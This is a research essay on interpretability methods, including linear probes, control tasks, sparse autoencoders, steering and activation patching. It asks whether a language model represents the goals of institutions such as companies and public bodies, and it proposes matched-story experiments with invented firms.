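One difficulty is that a goal can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Adding a condition to a goal is always possible, and most behaviour will fit both versions. A company may want to sell more spinach, to sell more this quarter, or to sell more this quarter than its main rival. A probe trained on the label "wants to sell more" could be detecting any of these. This seems to be mostly a practical problem. A coarse label is good enough if the difference never matters. If a researcher needs to know whether the company cares about its rival, testing the probe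 on a story in which the rival goes bankrupt should help.

Another objection is that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse may have learned to look for something yellow, and it reaches cheese only because the cheese in its maze is yellow. An agency may likewise aim for 500 inspections a month, which keeps food safe only as long as inspectors look in the right places. Looking inside the agency would reveal the target but not whether meeting it keeps food safe. A world model differs from the mouse because it may represent both the agency and its surroundings. It could contain the target, the state of the food supply and the connection between them, and a probe could in principle read each separately.

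Rajcic and Søgaard also cite research on mice whose brain cells tracked their progress through a task, and argue that an animal can reach a goal without representing it. A language model might similarly track how far a recall has got without representing what the recall is for. A probe trained on finished and unfinished recalls could easily detect that progress instead of the goal.

### A thousand small networks

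Rajcic and Søgaard's most direct objection to probing is multiple realisability, the idea that very different mechanisms can pursue the same goal. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* gives an example from reinforcement learning. One learner receives shaped rewards, while another receives the original rewards but starts with higher or lower estimates of what its actions are worth. Wiewiora proved that the two learners make the same updates and, for a broad class of action-selection methods, behave indistinguishably. The extra incentive is in one learner's rewards and in the other's initial estimates.

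To test the idea on neural networks, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then used linear and non-linear classifiers to predict, from each network's raw weights, which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable result, neither type of classifier did better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly.

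At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Swapping two hidden neurons in a network, along with their connections, changes the order of its weights but not its output. A layer of ten neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026) describes this as a key challenge for predicting a network's properties from its weights. Nothing makes separately trained networks settle on the same order, so a classifier that relies on a certain weight being in a certain place will fail even if every network works in the same way. A linear network computes the same thing as a single matrix, the product of its layers, so one could probably have identified the task by multiplying the layers together.

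Other researchers have read more from raw weights, but their results vary greatly by classifier and dataset. In *MLDS* (2021), the best classifiers were 99% to 100% accurate at identifying which of five training sets a network had learned from. With a hundred training sets, the best accuracy was 46%, where guessing would give 1%. In *An open dataset of neural networks for hypernetwork research* (2025), which had ten classes, a simple classifier, naive Bayes, was right 72% of the time, while logistic regression was right 10% of the time, no better than chance. Someone who tried only logistic regression might have concluded that the weights contained no information about the task.

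A probe for a company's goal would read activations within one trained model, which is much easier than working across networks. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) notes that reordering the neurons in a layer reorders its activations in the same way, so a probe trained on one network can't simply be used on another. Within a single network, the order stays the same for every prompt, so a direction learned from stories about one company refers to the same neurons in stories about another. The experiment also concerned what each network was trained to do, not how a network represents someone else's goals. It is therefore weak evidence against probing a language model for the goals of institutions.

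Multiple realisability can be a problem even within one model. A model might predict Toyota's behaviour from memorised history and an invented carmaker's from a general idea of what carmakers want, and a probe trained on Toyota would fail on the invented firm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks so small that researchers could list every candidate explanation of how they compute simple logical rules. It found that several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), explanations also depend on the level of detail the researcher chooses. One description of a circuit might refer to a cabinet's aim and another to the ministers' votes, and both could be faithful on the cases tested until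 the researcher tries replacing members of the cabinet.

### What institutions add

Institutions have mission statements but don't always follow them. Suppose a researcher labels 100 public bodies with the purpose their decisions actually serve, and for 90 of them this is also the official purpose. A probe that recognises only official purposes will score 90%, which looks like a success. The researcher can discover the problem only by checking the probe's results on the other ten.

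An institution's stated goal can differ from the one it acts on, and it isn't obvious which the label should record. If an environment ministry promises cleaner rivers but gives way whenever a large employer objects, a model needs the promise to predict the ministry's press releases and its history of concessions to predict which permits it grants. A good world model would probably represent both, so two probes trained on different labels could both be right.

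Goals are also nested. Suppose a food agency wants less contaminated meat, the agriculture ministry it belongs to wants to protect meat exports, and the government above them wants to be re-elected. Closing a dirty slaughterhouse serves all three goals. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a decision can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the decision looks at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. So if the agency can affect exports only by reducing contamination, its behaviour will fit "wants less contamination" at least as well as "wants more exports", whichever it ultimately cares about.

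The agency's goal and the government's can conflict when a decision also affects the government's goal by another route. If the slaughterhouse is the largest employer in a marginal constituency, closing it serves the agency's goal, but the government may lose the seat. Only cases like this would show whether a probe detects the agency's goal or the government's.

Institutions also respond to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. Similarly, a government that gathers its army at a border may want a war or only a concession. An annotator can't label the troop movement without a theory of what the government expects its neighbour to do.

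Finally, the goal attributed to an institution depends partly on the observer. When a central bank raises interest rates, one economist may say that it wants to stop inflation and another that it wants to protect lenders. Averaging their labels would give the bank a mixture of the two goals, which neither economist believes it has. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and judgments of governments probably vary at least as much. A model trained on both economists' writing may represent both explanations without using either to predict the next rate decision. In that case, a probe that recovers the annotators' label would detect a representation of an opinion about the bank rather than of the bank's goal.

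### Comparing named goals

A researcher can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing a few candidate goals instead of searching for the spinach company's one true goal. The researcher works out which actions would best serve each candidate, then checks which candidate best matches the model's predictions.

| Situation | Clear the shops | Look responsible | Save money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a public recall works, and the fine for doing nothing is huge | Public recall | Public recall | Public recall |
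| Quiet removal is possible and cheap | Quiet removal | Public recall | Quiet removal |
| Quiet removal costs more than the fine | Quiet removal | Public recall | Do nothing |

Stories of the first kind are useless for choosing between the candidates, however many of them the researcher collects. Suppose there are ten independent stories of the second kind, with only public recall and quiet removal on offer, and that a company takes the option that best serves its goal 80% of the time. The model predicts quiet removal in eight stories and a public recall in two. The ratio between the probabilities of this result for "clear the shops" and "look responsible" is then

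(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / (0.2⁸ × 0.8²) = 4⁶ = 4,096

This is strong evidence against the publicity goal, but "save money" fits exactly as well as "clear the shops", and only stories of the third kind can distinguish between them. The 80% is also an assumption about how well companies choose, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that no amount of observation can supply assumptions of this sort. The researcher has to state the figure in advance, and can check whether the result holds with a different one.

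A researcher can test a probe with the same comparison. If the probe's reading early in a story predicts which goal the model's continuation will follow when the candidate goals later call for different actions, then the probe has found something that works like that goal and unlike the others. Someone may still propose later that the company only wanted to satisfy its insurer, and the researcher would then have to write stories in which satisfying the insurer calls for a different action from the goal the probe appeared to find.

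## Probing tests that separate an institution's goal from its members and its name

A probe that distinguishes a company that wants to clear the shops from one that wants to look responsible may be responding to the chief executive's ambitions, the staff's views, or just the fact that the company sells spinach, rather than to the company's goal. Researchers can rule out many of these possibilities by choosing the probe's training and test stories carefully.

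### How to train a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an institution pursues growth, it then converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the activation had only two numbers, h = (2, −1), and training had produced w = (0.8, 0.3) and b = −0.5. The total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and the probability of growth would be 0.69.

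Training usually goes as follows:

1. Run the language model on labelled stories and save the activation at a chosen layer and token.
2. Divide the institutions into training, validation and test groups, keeping all stories about one institution in the same group.
3. Adjust w and b on the training group to make the correct labels more probable, with a penalty for large weights.
4. Use the validation group to choose the layer and the size of the penalty, then measure accuracy once on the test group.

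The separate test group is essential because a probe can fit its training labels perfectly even if they are random. An activation may contain 4,000 numbers, and with that many weights and only 200 stories, a perfect fit is almost always possible.

An even simpler method may work equally well. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied how 11 language models represent whether an answer is correct. They reduced the activations to a few dimensions, averaged them separately for right and wrong answers, and classified each new answer by which average its activations were closer to. This did about as well as a trained probe. For GPT-2, 25 labelled examples were enough to reach 90% of full-data performance, which is encouraging for probing institutional goals, where reliable labels are scarce.

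### Familiar data, new data and use by the model

High accuracy on a test group can mean less than it seems. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, distinguish three claims about a probe:

- Weak decodability means that the probe works on new examples of the same kind as its training data.
- Strong decodability means that it keeps working, without retraining, when researchers change the input in a way that changes the right answer.
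- Steerability means that shifting the activation along the probe's direction changes the model's behaviour as the corresponding change in the input would.

In one study, researchers examined a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. Their probe very accurately estimated how much of a task remained, from 1 at the start to 0 at the end (R² = 0.95). They then changed the instruction from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate" but kept the same images of the arm moving the pear. A probe that tracked the instructed task should have shown that the apple task had hardly begun, but the probe's estimate barely changed, probably because it relied on the images alone.

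A second probe, placed at a deeper layer and also trained on swapped instructions, did respond to the change. Its R² on the original instructions was only 0.33, partly because the researchers had no true labels for the swapped tasks and had to assume no progress on them. Steering with the first probe's direction didn't work.

A goal probe could fail in the same way. If every growing company in the training stories hires staff, the probe may detect hiring rather than the goal, and it will still do well on new companies from similar stories. Changing a company's purpose while it keeps hiring would test for this, just as swapping the pear for the apple does. Probing can establish the first two claims, but the third requires an intervention.

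### Control tasks, new names and simple baselines

A probe can also score well by detecting the institution instead of its goal. If fifty training stories are about Toyota and all are labelled "growth", the probe can learn to output "growth" whenever it detects Toyota.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure this danger for probes that identify parts of speech. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

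selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task was much weaker evidence about the language model, because the network could have memorised nearly everything.

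Judging layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer of the language model ELMo than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer. Company names may likewise be easier to recognise in the early layers of newer models.

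Not everyone accepts selectivity as a criterion. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions penalising probes for memorising, and argues that more complex probes are less likely to mislead researchers about what a model has learned. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control tasks made one type of probe appear the least selective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Control tasks are still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent survey, presents them as a baseline for probe performance.

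For institutions, a simpler safeguard against memorised names is to test on names left out of the probe's training data. A random label memorised for Toyota doesn't help the probe predict the label of an unfamiliar company, so accuracy on the control task falls to chance.

The training data should also include several institutions for each goal. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes accent probes trained on recordings in which the Welsh and New Zealand accents each came from one speaker. Those probes couldn't fully separate the accent from the speaker's voice. Similarly, a probe that learned "wants stable prices" from a single central bank couldn't fully separate that goal from the bank's other characteristics.

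Replacing an institution's name with a description doesn't necessarily hide which institution is meant. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that a model represents "the country of the Eiffel Tower" using the direction supplied by the name "France". In Llama 3 8B, 91.5% of attention heads represented a country's name as more similar to indirect mentions of that country than to mentions of other countries. A probe could therefore recognise a ministry from a description of its building.

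Researchers also need to check whether a much simpler method would work as well as the probe. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) trained probes on moral questions that referred either to a rule or to the consequences of an action. The questions followed a factorial design, in which the right answer was "acceptable" half the time for each type, so a probe couldn't identify the type from the answer. In one model, the probe's readings correlated at 0.90 with the type of question and only 0.03 with the answer.

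Shi's probe was right on every new question built from the same templates, but so were two models that only counted words or word pairs. The results were very different on 32 questions with entirely new wording.

| Method | Same templates | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of activations | 100% | 59.4% |
| Word counts | 100% | 50.0% |
| Word-pair counts | 100% | 43.8% |
| Hand-written list of keywords | 87.9% | 75.0% |

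The probe got 19 of the 32 questions right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 19% of the time. So a factorial design can separate two properties without showing that the probe detects anything deeper than wording. A goal probe needs the same baselines, plus the static word vectors that Barenholtz used for places.

### A probe that reads only the sector

Suppose researchers have labelled 100 technology firms, 80 of which pursue growth, and 100 utilities, 20 of which do. A probe that reads only a firm's sector will predict "growth" for every technology firm and "no growth" for every utility. It will classify 80 firms in each group correctly, for an overall accuracy of 80%.

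Testing on new firms doesn't expose this shortcut as long as they come from the same mix. The control task doesn't expose it either, because random labels attached to names are unrelated to sectors. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Balancing the labels this way is sensible when positive cases are rare, but it doesn't expose the shortcut here because exactly half of the 200 firms already pursue growth.

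The solution is to balance the goals within each sector, for example by testing on 20 firms with each goal from each sector.

| Test set | Technology firms right | Utilities right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 firms | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| 80 firms, balanced within sectors | 20 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 50% |

A probe may also rely on sector for only some firms. If it correctly identifies the goals of half the firms in each sector and predicts the rest from their sector, it will score 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% on the original firms and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% on the balanced ones. Reporting only the 90% would be misleading, although the drop doesn't mean that the probe is useless.

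Probes in other fields have relied on similar shortcuts. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports that probes meant to measure how well people write in a foreign language tended to detect the language and topic of the text.

Leaving whole sectors out of the probe's training data can also help, because a goal probe that works on both banks and insurers might still fail on railways. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) reports probes that were nearly perfect within finance, medicine and transport, but less accurate when trained in one field and tested in another. Between finance and medicine, the AUC (the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance) was 0.80 to 0.96. Between transport and either of the others, it was only 0.52 to 0.74.

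### Whether sparse autoencoders do better

If a sparse autoencoder had a feature for "this institution pursues growth", a probe that used only a few of its features might be less likely to pick up the institution's sector.

So far, the evidence is mostly against the hope that sparse autoencoders improve probes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its performance on test data. They chose a sparse autoencoder probe for 14 tasks, but including these probes among the options slightly lowered average test performance. Including them also didn't help on average when examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example in language, sparse autoencoder probes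 often did worse than plain ones.

Newer work hasn't changed this conclusion much. The improved design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beats older sparse autoencoders on one benchmark but only marginally on Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the true features are known. Plain probes there averaged 0.974 on F1, a score that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, while the best sparse autoencoder reached about 0.88.

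*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions that keep some of their parts random. Probes using one feature scored 0.766 on the trained version and 0.709 on a partly random one. Probes using five features scored 0.874 and 0.779, a wider gap. So a single feature that predicts an institution's goal fairly well isn't good evidence that the autoencoder has found a natural unit of the model's computation.

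Individual features can still help researchers understand a probe. When Kantamneni and colleagues used eight features to detect the phrase "living room", one of the features responded to materials for scientific experiments. Dropping the less relevant features improved performance on the altered test texts. If a growth probe depended on a feature for software, researchers would know to check whether the probe was detecting the sector. But the absence of such a feature shows little. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted one kind of measurement error with an AUC of 0.925, although no single feature passed the tests for it.

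For institutional goals, then, a plain linear probe seems the better starting point.

### Choosing where to probe

How easily a probe can decode a goal may vary from one word to the next. Training a probe at every token and layer takes a lot of compute, and picking the best of thousands of results makes false positives more likely.

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, propose a way to choose without labels. Their method uses the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how small changes in an activation affect the model's final layer, on average, and uses this to work out which words the model is inclined to produce. The researcher lists the vocabulary V for a subject, and the "loudness" of that subject at an activation a is the logarithm of the total probability that the lens gives to those words:

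loudness(a) = log Σ JLens(a)ᵥ, summed over every word v in V

For growth, V might contain "grow", "expand" and "bigger". If their probabilities at some token were 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, they would sum to 0.04, and the loudness would be ln 0.04 ≈ −3.2. At a token where they summed to 0.001, the loudness would be about −6.9.

Dimofte and colleagues tested this on GPT-OSS-20B as it reasoned about the mazes Arghal and colleagues had used. They trained linear probes on random tokens to predict the model's next move. The probes were right 75.1% of the time on tokens where direction words were loud and 65.5% of the time on random tokens. Guessing would give 25%. Accuracy rose steadily with loudness, even after the researchers removed the direction words and the two tokens on either side. The loudness of the maze's layout, an unrelated subject, didn't predict accuracy.

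The J-lens was less useful for choosing a layer. The loudest layer was among the best, but choosing it wasn't clearly better than picking a middle layer. The lens also couldn't replace the probe, since using it directly to predict the move gave 26.6% accuracy, close to chance. The evidence comes from two models, one kind of maze and one clearly decodable subject, so it is unclear whether loudness would work for goals in news stories.

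A strong signal for growth words might show where the model is processing something about growth, but it would not show whose growth it is. For example, the model might be about to write "expand" because the manager is ambitious. Signal strength could still help researchers narrow down the tokens, as long as they choose them before seeing any test results.

### A proposed experiment with shepherds, companies and sand

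The following experiment is a proposal that nobody appears to have run. Like the brain studies it draws on, it uses matched sentences and a separately trained test for individual minds, but it adds the controls those studies lacked.

The researchers invent 120 names, such as "Corvane". In different stories, each name belongs to a shepherd, a farming company, several campers who don't know one another, or a sand dune. Every story ends with "This spring," followed by the name, and the probe reads the activation at the name's last token. Stories that share a name end with the same words, so any difference in their activations must come from earlier in the story.

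None of the stories uses verbs such as "wants", "hopes" or "believes". The company's purpose comes from a charter that took effect in January. Five details vary independently.

| Detail | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | "As many sheep as possible" | "Two years' costs in the bank" |
| Most members | Have put their savings into new businesses | Keep their savings in the bank |
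| Leader | Has started three companies | Has run one shop for thirty years |
| Record | Has moved onto another field in each of the last five years | Has stayed in the same field for five years |
| Next field | Dry and for sale | Under water |

This gives 2⁵ = 32 stories about each company. Every combination is equally common, so the leader, for example, doesn't predict the charter. Each name also appears with both charters, so the sectors will be balanced too if the researchers later add railways and banks.

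A probe could still succeed by looking for the word "sheep". To prevent this, every story mentions both purposes, one in force and the other in a rejected draft, in random order. The shepherd's list for the year has a single entry, which expresses the same two purposes in different words, and her relatives and a neighbour replace the members and leader. The campers and the dune have no purpose, so in their stories the two statements of purpose appear on an old poster in the car park and on its replacement. The campers' stories retain the savings habits, the record and the next field, while the dune's retain only the record and the next field.

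The researchers then take these steps:

1. They train a goal probe only on stories about shepherds, using 60 of the names, and choose its settings with another 20.
2. They apply it unchanged to companies with the remaining 40 names, and compare the same readings with the charter, the members, the leader and the record in turn.
3. They do the reverse, training a probe on companies' charters and testing it on shepherds.
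4. They apply the shepherd probe to the campers and the dunes.
5. They train a separate probe to tell shepherds from companies, and check that its readings are unrelated to those of the goal probe.
6. They repeat everything with shuffled labels, word counts, a list of keywords and static word vectors.

The fifth step uses a separate probe to check whether the model distinguishes the company from a shepherd. If it didn't, successful transfer of the goal probe between the two would reveal little about institutions. Passing this check is only a minimum requirement, because the separate probe might succeed just by detecting the word "company" in the story.

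The 32 stories about one company are not independent evidence, so it is fairer to average the readings for each of the 40 test names and count how many names have a higher average with the "sheep" charter than with the "bank" charter. Chance alone would produce a count of 26 or more about 4% of the time.

### What each account predicts

The table assumes that the model represents the goals of shepherds and companies along the same direction, and that the population account involves members' aims as well as their number.

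| Test | Agent | Population | Leader | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shepherd probe on companies | Follows the charter | Follows the members | Follows the leader | No consistent result once wording is balanced |
| Probe trained on charters, tested on shepherds | Works | Fails | Fails | Fails when the wording changes |
| Next field is under water instead of dry | Reading stays the same | Reading stays the same | Reading stays the same | Reading may change |
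| Shepherd probe on campers | No consistent result | Follows the campers' habits | No consistent result | May follow the poster |
| Shepherd probe on dunes | No consistent result | No consistent result | No consistent result | May follow the poster or the record |

Varying whether the next field is flooded helps to separate a goal from a planned action. A company that is supposed to keep as many sheep as possible might buy the field if it is dry, but rent pasture elsewhere if it is under water. A probe for "buys land" should therefore give different readings in the two cases, while a probe for the goal should give the same reading in both.

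The second row needs care because a probe trained on companies could decode the charter from the text even if the model doesn't use it. Such a probe would do well on new companies under any of the four accounts, so its performance on shepherds, whose lists use different words, is more informative.

A harder problem is that staff usually do what their employer's charter requires. The model might represent each worker as trying to keep more sheep while at work, whatever they do with their own savings. The goal probe would then follow the charter, as the agent account predicts, even though the model represented only individuals' aims. It could help to add stories in which the leader and every member have resigned and the company has not yet replaced them. If the probe's reading still follows the charter, it can't be explained by the aims of current workers, though the model might be representing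 the aims of future ones.

The experiment also would not fully rule out a routine, since the model could have learned a separate rule for each situation. Adding situations in which the usual responses fail would make that explanation less plausible.

### When a probe fails to transfer

Even if the probe trained on shepherds does no better than guessing on companies, the model may still represent what companies are trying to do.

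Cho and colleagues trained probes to recognise correct answers on one set of questions and tested them on three others, where the average AUC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On a fifth dataset, the same probes scored 0.18 to 0.47, worse than guessing. A probe trained directly on that dataset reached 0.99, so the information was present, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the one for the original questions.

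After a failure, the first step is to train a probe directly on companies. If that fails too, even with more flexible probes and at other layers and tokens, the model probably doesn't represent the charter's purpose in an accessible form at the company's name. It might still compute the purpose later, when it has to predict an action, as the model in Prakash and colleagues' study seemed to do with Carla's belief. If the direct probe succeeds, the model may represent companies' goals differently from people's, or the probe may only be picking up information from the charter.

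Training a probe on several kinds of data can restore its transfer to new data. Cho and colleagues trained probes on several datasets and tested them on one they had held out, which raised the average AUC to between 0.73 and 0.91 for models with at least a billion parameters. For institutions, researchers could train probes on examples about shepherds, schools and football clubs, then test them on examples about farming companies.

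Researchers should be careful about using labels from the companies themselves to fix a probe that fails on them. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports that a deception probe using only 8 to 15 well-chosen components of the activations nearly matched one trained on the new data, but the search for those components used labels from the new data. The result shows that some direction works in both settings, which is weaker evidence than a probe that transfers without those labels.

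The probe could also fail only partly, with its output matching the leader's goal in small companies and the charter's in large ones. That result would be informative, but averaging over all companies would hide it.

### From invented institutions to real ones

A probe that works for Corvane might not work for Toyota. The model has no information about Corvane beyond the story, but it may predict Toyota's behaviour from memorised history.

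In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) show that a probe can recover information from a story even when that information doesn't determine the model's answer. They gave eight models questions about fictional worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe trained only on ordinary questions recovered the answer that fitted the fictional world at least 96.9% of the time. The models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time. Similarly, if a story gave Toyota a new charter, a probe's output might match the charter while the model kept predicting what Toyota usually does.

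The invented stories also vary an institution's purpose, members and leader independently, which rarely happens in real companies. Most news reports don't mention a charter, so a probe trained on clear statements of purpose may fail when the only evidence is a year of scattered decisions.

If a language model writes the stories, the probes might also learn its style. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam using a few real emails and artificial ones written by GPT-4o-mini. Doubling the number of examples with artificial emails helped about as much as doubling it with real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many led to worse performance than doubling, apparently because the probes learned the artificial emails' style. People should therefore write at least some of the test stories.

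Training a probe on more varied tasks should help it transfer to new ones, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained their progress probe on different combinations of robot tasks and tested it on the rest. R² for the best combination rose from about 0.39 with one training task to 0.85 with eight, but the average over all combinations stopped improving at around 0.37. Some combinations transferred badly however many tasks they contained. A study of institutions should therefore report results for every sector it leaves out, not just the one that worked best.

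A first test on real institutions could use public bodies whose legal purpose changed on a known date while most of their staff stayed. Researchers would apply the probe to reports from before and after the change, after removing any mention of the new law. A similar body whose purpose didn't change would show whether the readings had shifted only because news coverage had changed. Bodies that changed their director but not their purpose would show whether the probe was detecting a change in leadership instead. There may not be many suitable cases, and a new law doesn't always change what an organisation does, so researchers would also have to check each body's later decisions.

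## Steering and attribution as causal tests

Even if a probe can track a public body's legal purpose through a change of director and staff, the model might predict the body's decisions from something else. Likewise, it may predict that Corvane, the invented farming company, will buy the next field only because Corvane has moved onto another field in each of the last five years. To test whether the model uses the represented purpose, a researcher has to alter it inside the network and see whether the prediction changes.

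### Information that a network carries but doesn't need

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies small transformers trained on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. A probe could decode how many brackets were open at any point, but removing the directions that carried this number hardly affected accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. The networks had only two layers, and further tests suggested that the decodable information helped to direct attention, so the networks may have made some use of it.

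A larger model shows the same gap between what a probe can decode and what affects the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that predicts from the activations of Gemma 2 9B whether a statement is true. They split the activations into sparse autoencoder features, then ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's answer of "True" or "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that were in both changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

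A model can also use information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing certain middle-layer activations changed the answer, although probes could read little about the count from them. So a probe's failure to find a goal variable doesn't prove that the model lacks one.

### How to steer

Researchers who want to steer a model's predictions about Corvane could proceed as follows:

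1. Write many pairs of stories that differ only in the company's charter, one favouring sheep and the other savings.
2. Run the model on every story and save the activation at the same layer and token.
3. Average the activations for each charter and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, v.
4. Run the model on a new story. At the chosen layer, replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
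5. Compare the predicted actions with those from the unaltered run. Repeat with other values of α, including negative ones, and with random vectors of the same length.

If the average is (3, 1) for the sheep charter and (1, 2) for the savings charter, v is (2, −1). With α = 0.5, an activation of (1.5, 2) becomes (2.5, 1.5).

Whether steering works can depend on the layer. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to steer models from answering London to answering Paris. This worked at a late layer of two models but had no effect at the middle layer, the usual choice, even though a flexible probe could recover much factual information there. Billa could predict which concepts would respond to steering by applying the model's final output step to earlier layers and checking whether the right word ranked first. Across 24 concepts, this measure had a rank correlation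 of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering in five models. However, the measure requires single-token answers, and few institutional goals can be expressed in one token.

### How to patch

Activation patching copies an activation that the model produced on one text into its processing of another:

1. Run the model on a source story, in which the company has the savings charter, and save the activation at one layer and token.
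2. Run the model on a target story with the sheep charter, up to the same layer.
3. Replace the target's activation with the saved one and let the model finish.
4. Compare the prediction with those from the two unaltered runs.
5. Repeat at other layers and tokens to find out where the copy makes a difference.

A whole activation carries everything that differs between the stories. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a narrower version, the interchange intervention, which copies only the part that encodes one variable. If a single direction u of length one encodes the company's goal, the new activation is

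h′ = h_target + [(h_source − h_target) · u] u

With u = (0.6, 0.8), patching a target of (1, 2) with a source of (5, 3) along u gives (2.92, 4.56). The target's component along u is now 5.4, the same as the source's, and its component perpendicular to u is unchanged.

### A simulated person who divides money

*Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation* (Ma, 2025) applied steering to a simulated person's characteristics. Llama 3.1 8B played the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give to another. Each prompt assigned the model a gender and an age between 20 and 60. It also stated whether the player could only give money, up to $20, or could also take up to $20, and whether the two players would meet afterwards.

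Without steering, the model got the arithmetic right in 571 of 1,000 games. It gave nothing in 200 of those and half in the other 371. The odds of giving something were 2.88 times as high when taking wasn't an option and 2.26 times as high when the players would meet. The estimated effect of a female persona was small and not statistically significant (coefficient 0.211, *p* = 0.26).

Ma obtained a vector for each variable by subtracting average activations, for example those for male personas from those for female ones. Vectors for different variables can overlap, so Ma removed the shared part:

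v₁ without v₂ = v₁ − [(v₁ · v₂) / ‖v₂‖²] v₂

If the gender vector were (3, 1) and the age vector (2, 0), removing the part of the gender vector that lies along the age vector would leave (0, 1). Ma also computed a decision vector, the difference between games in which the model gave $10 and games in which it gave nothing. Finally, Ma added to the activations only the part of the gender vector that lay along the decision vector, because the rest might change the model's style or stated reasons.

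Ma tested 61 steering strengths at each of 31 layers, running 1,000 games for each of the 1,891 combinations. Gender had a statistically significant effect on giving in 320 combinations (17%), and female personas gave more often in 315 of those. But they did so even when Ma steered away from "female", and steering strength had almost no correlation with the effect (below 0.05 in absolute value).

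These figures are close to what we would expect if steering had no effect. If the true effect of gender were always 0.211, the estimate without steering, roughly a fifth of the combinations would reach significance by chance, nearly all with a positive sign. The design also makes it hard to steer gender separately from other variables. Ma kept only the part of each vector that lies along the decision vector, so the injected vectors for gender, age and the rules of the game would all point along the same line and differ only in length and sign. The study shows that a model's activations contain separable information about a simulated person, some of it aligned with the person's decision, but it provides much weaker evidence that this information controls the decision.

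Ma's experiment also leaves the question about institutions open, since the player was one person with no members, and the model was acting as that person instead of predicting someone else. A version for institutions could have a charity or a company divide the money, with separate vectors for its charter, its leader and its staff. To test for a goal, it would be better to do the opposite of Ma's last step and remove the part of the vector that lies along the decision. Pushing a model directly towards "buy the field" should raise the probability of buying even if the field is under water, but the effect of a goal has to depend on such circumstances.

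### A proposed test: swapping the goals of two companies

Nobody appears to have run the following test. It uses the probing experiment's matched stories about two invented companies, Corvane and Ostrell. Their members, leaders, records and next fields match, but Corvane's charter calls for as many sheep as possible, while Ostrell's calls for enough money in the bank to cover two years' costs.

1. The researchers find the part of the activation that encodes the charter's purpose, using other company names.
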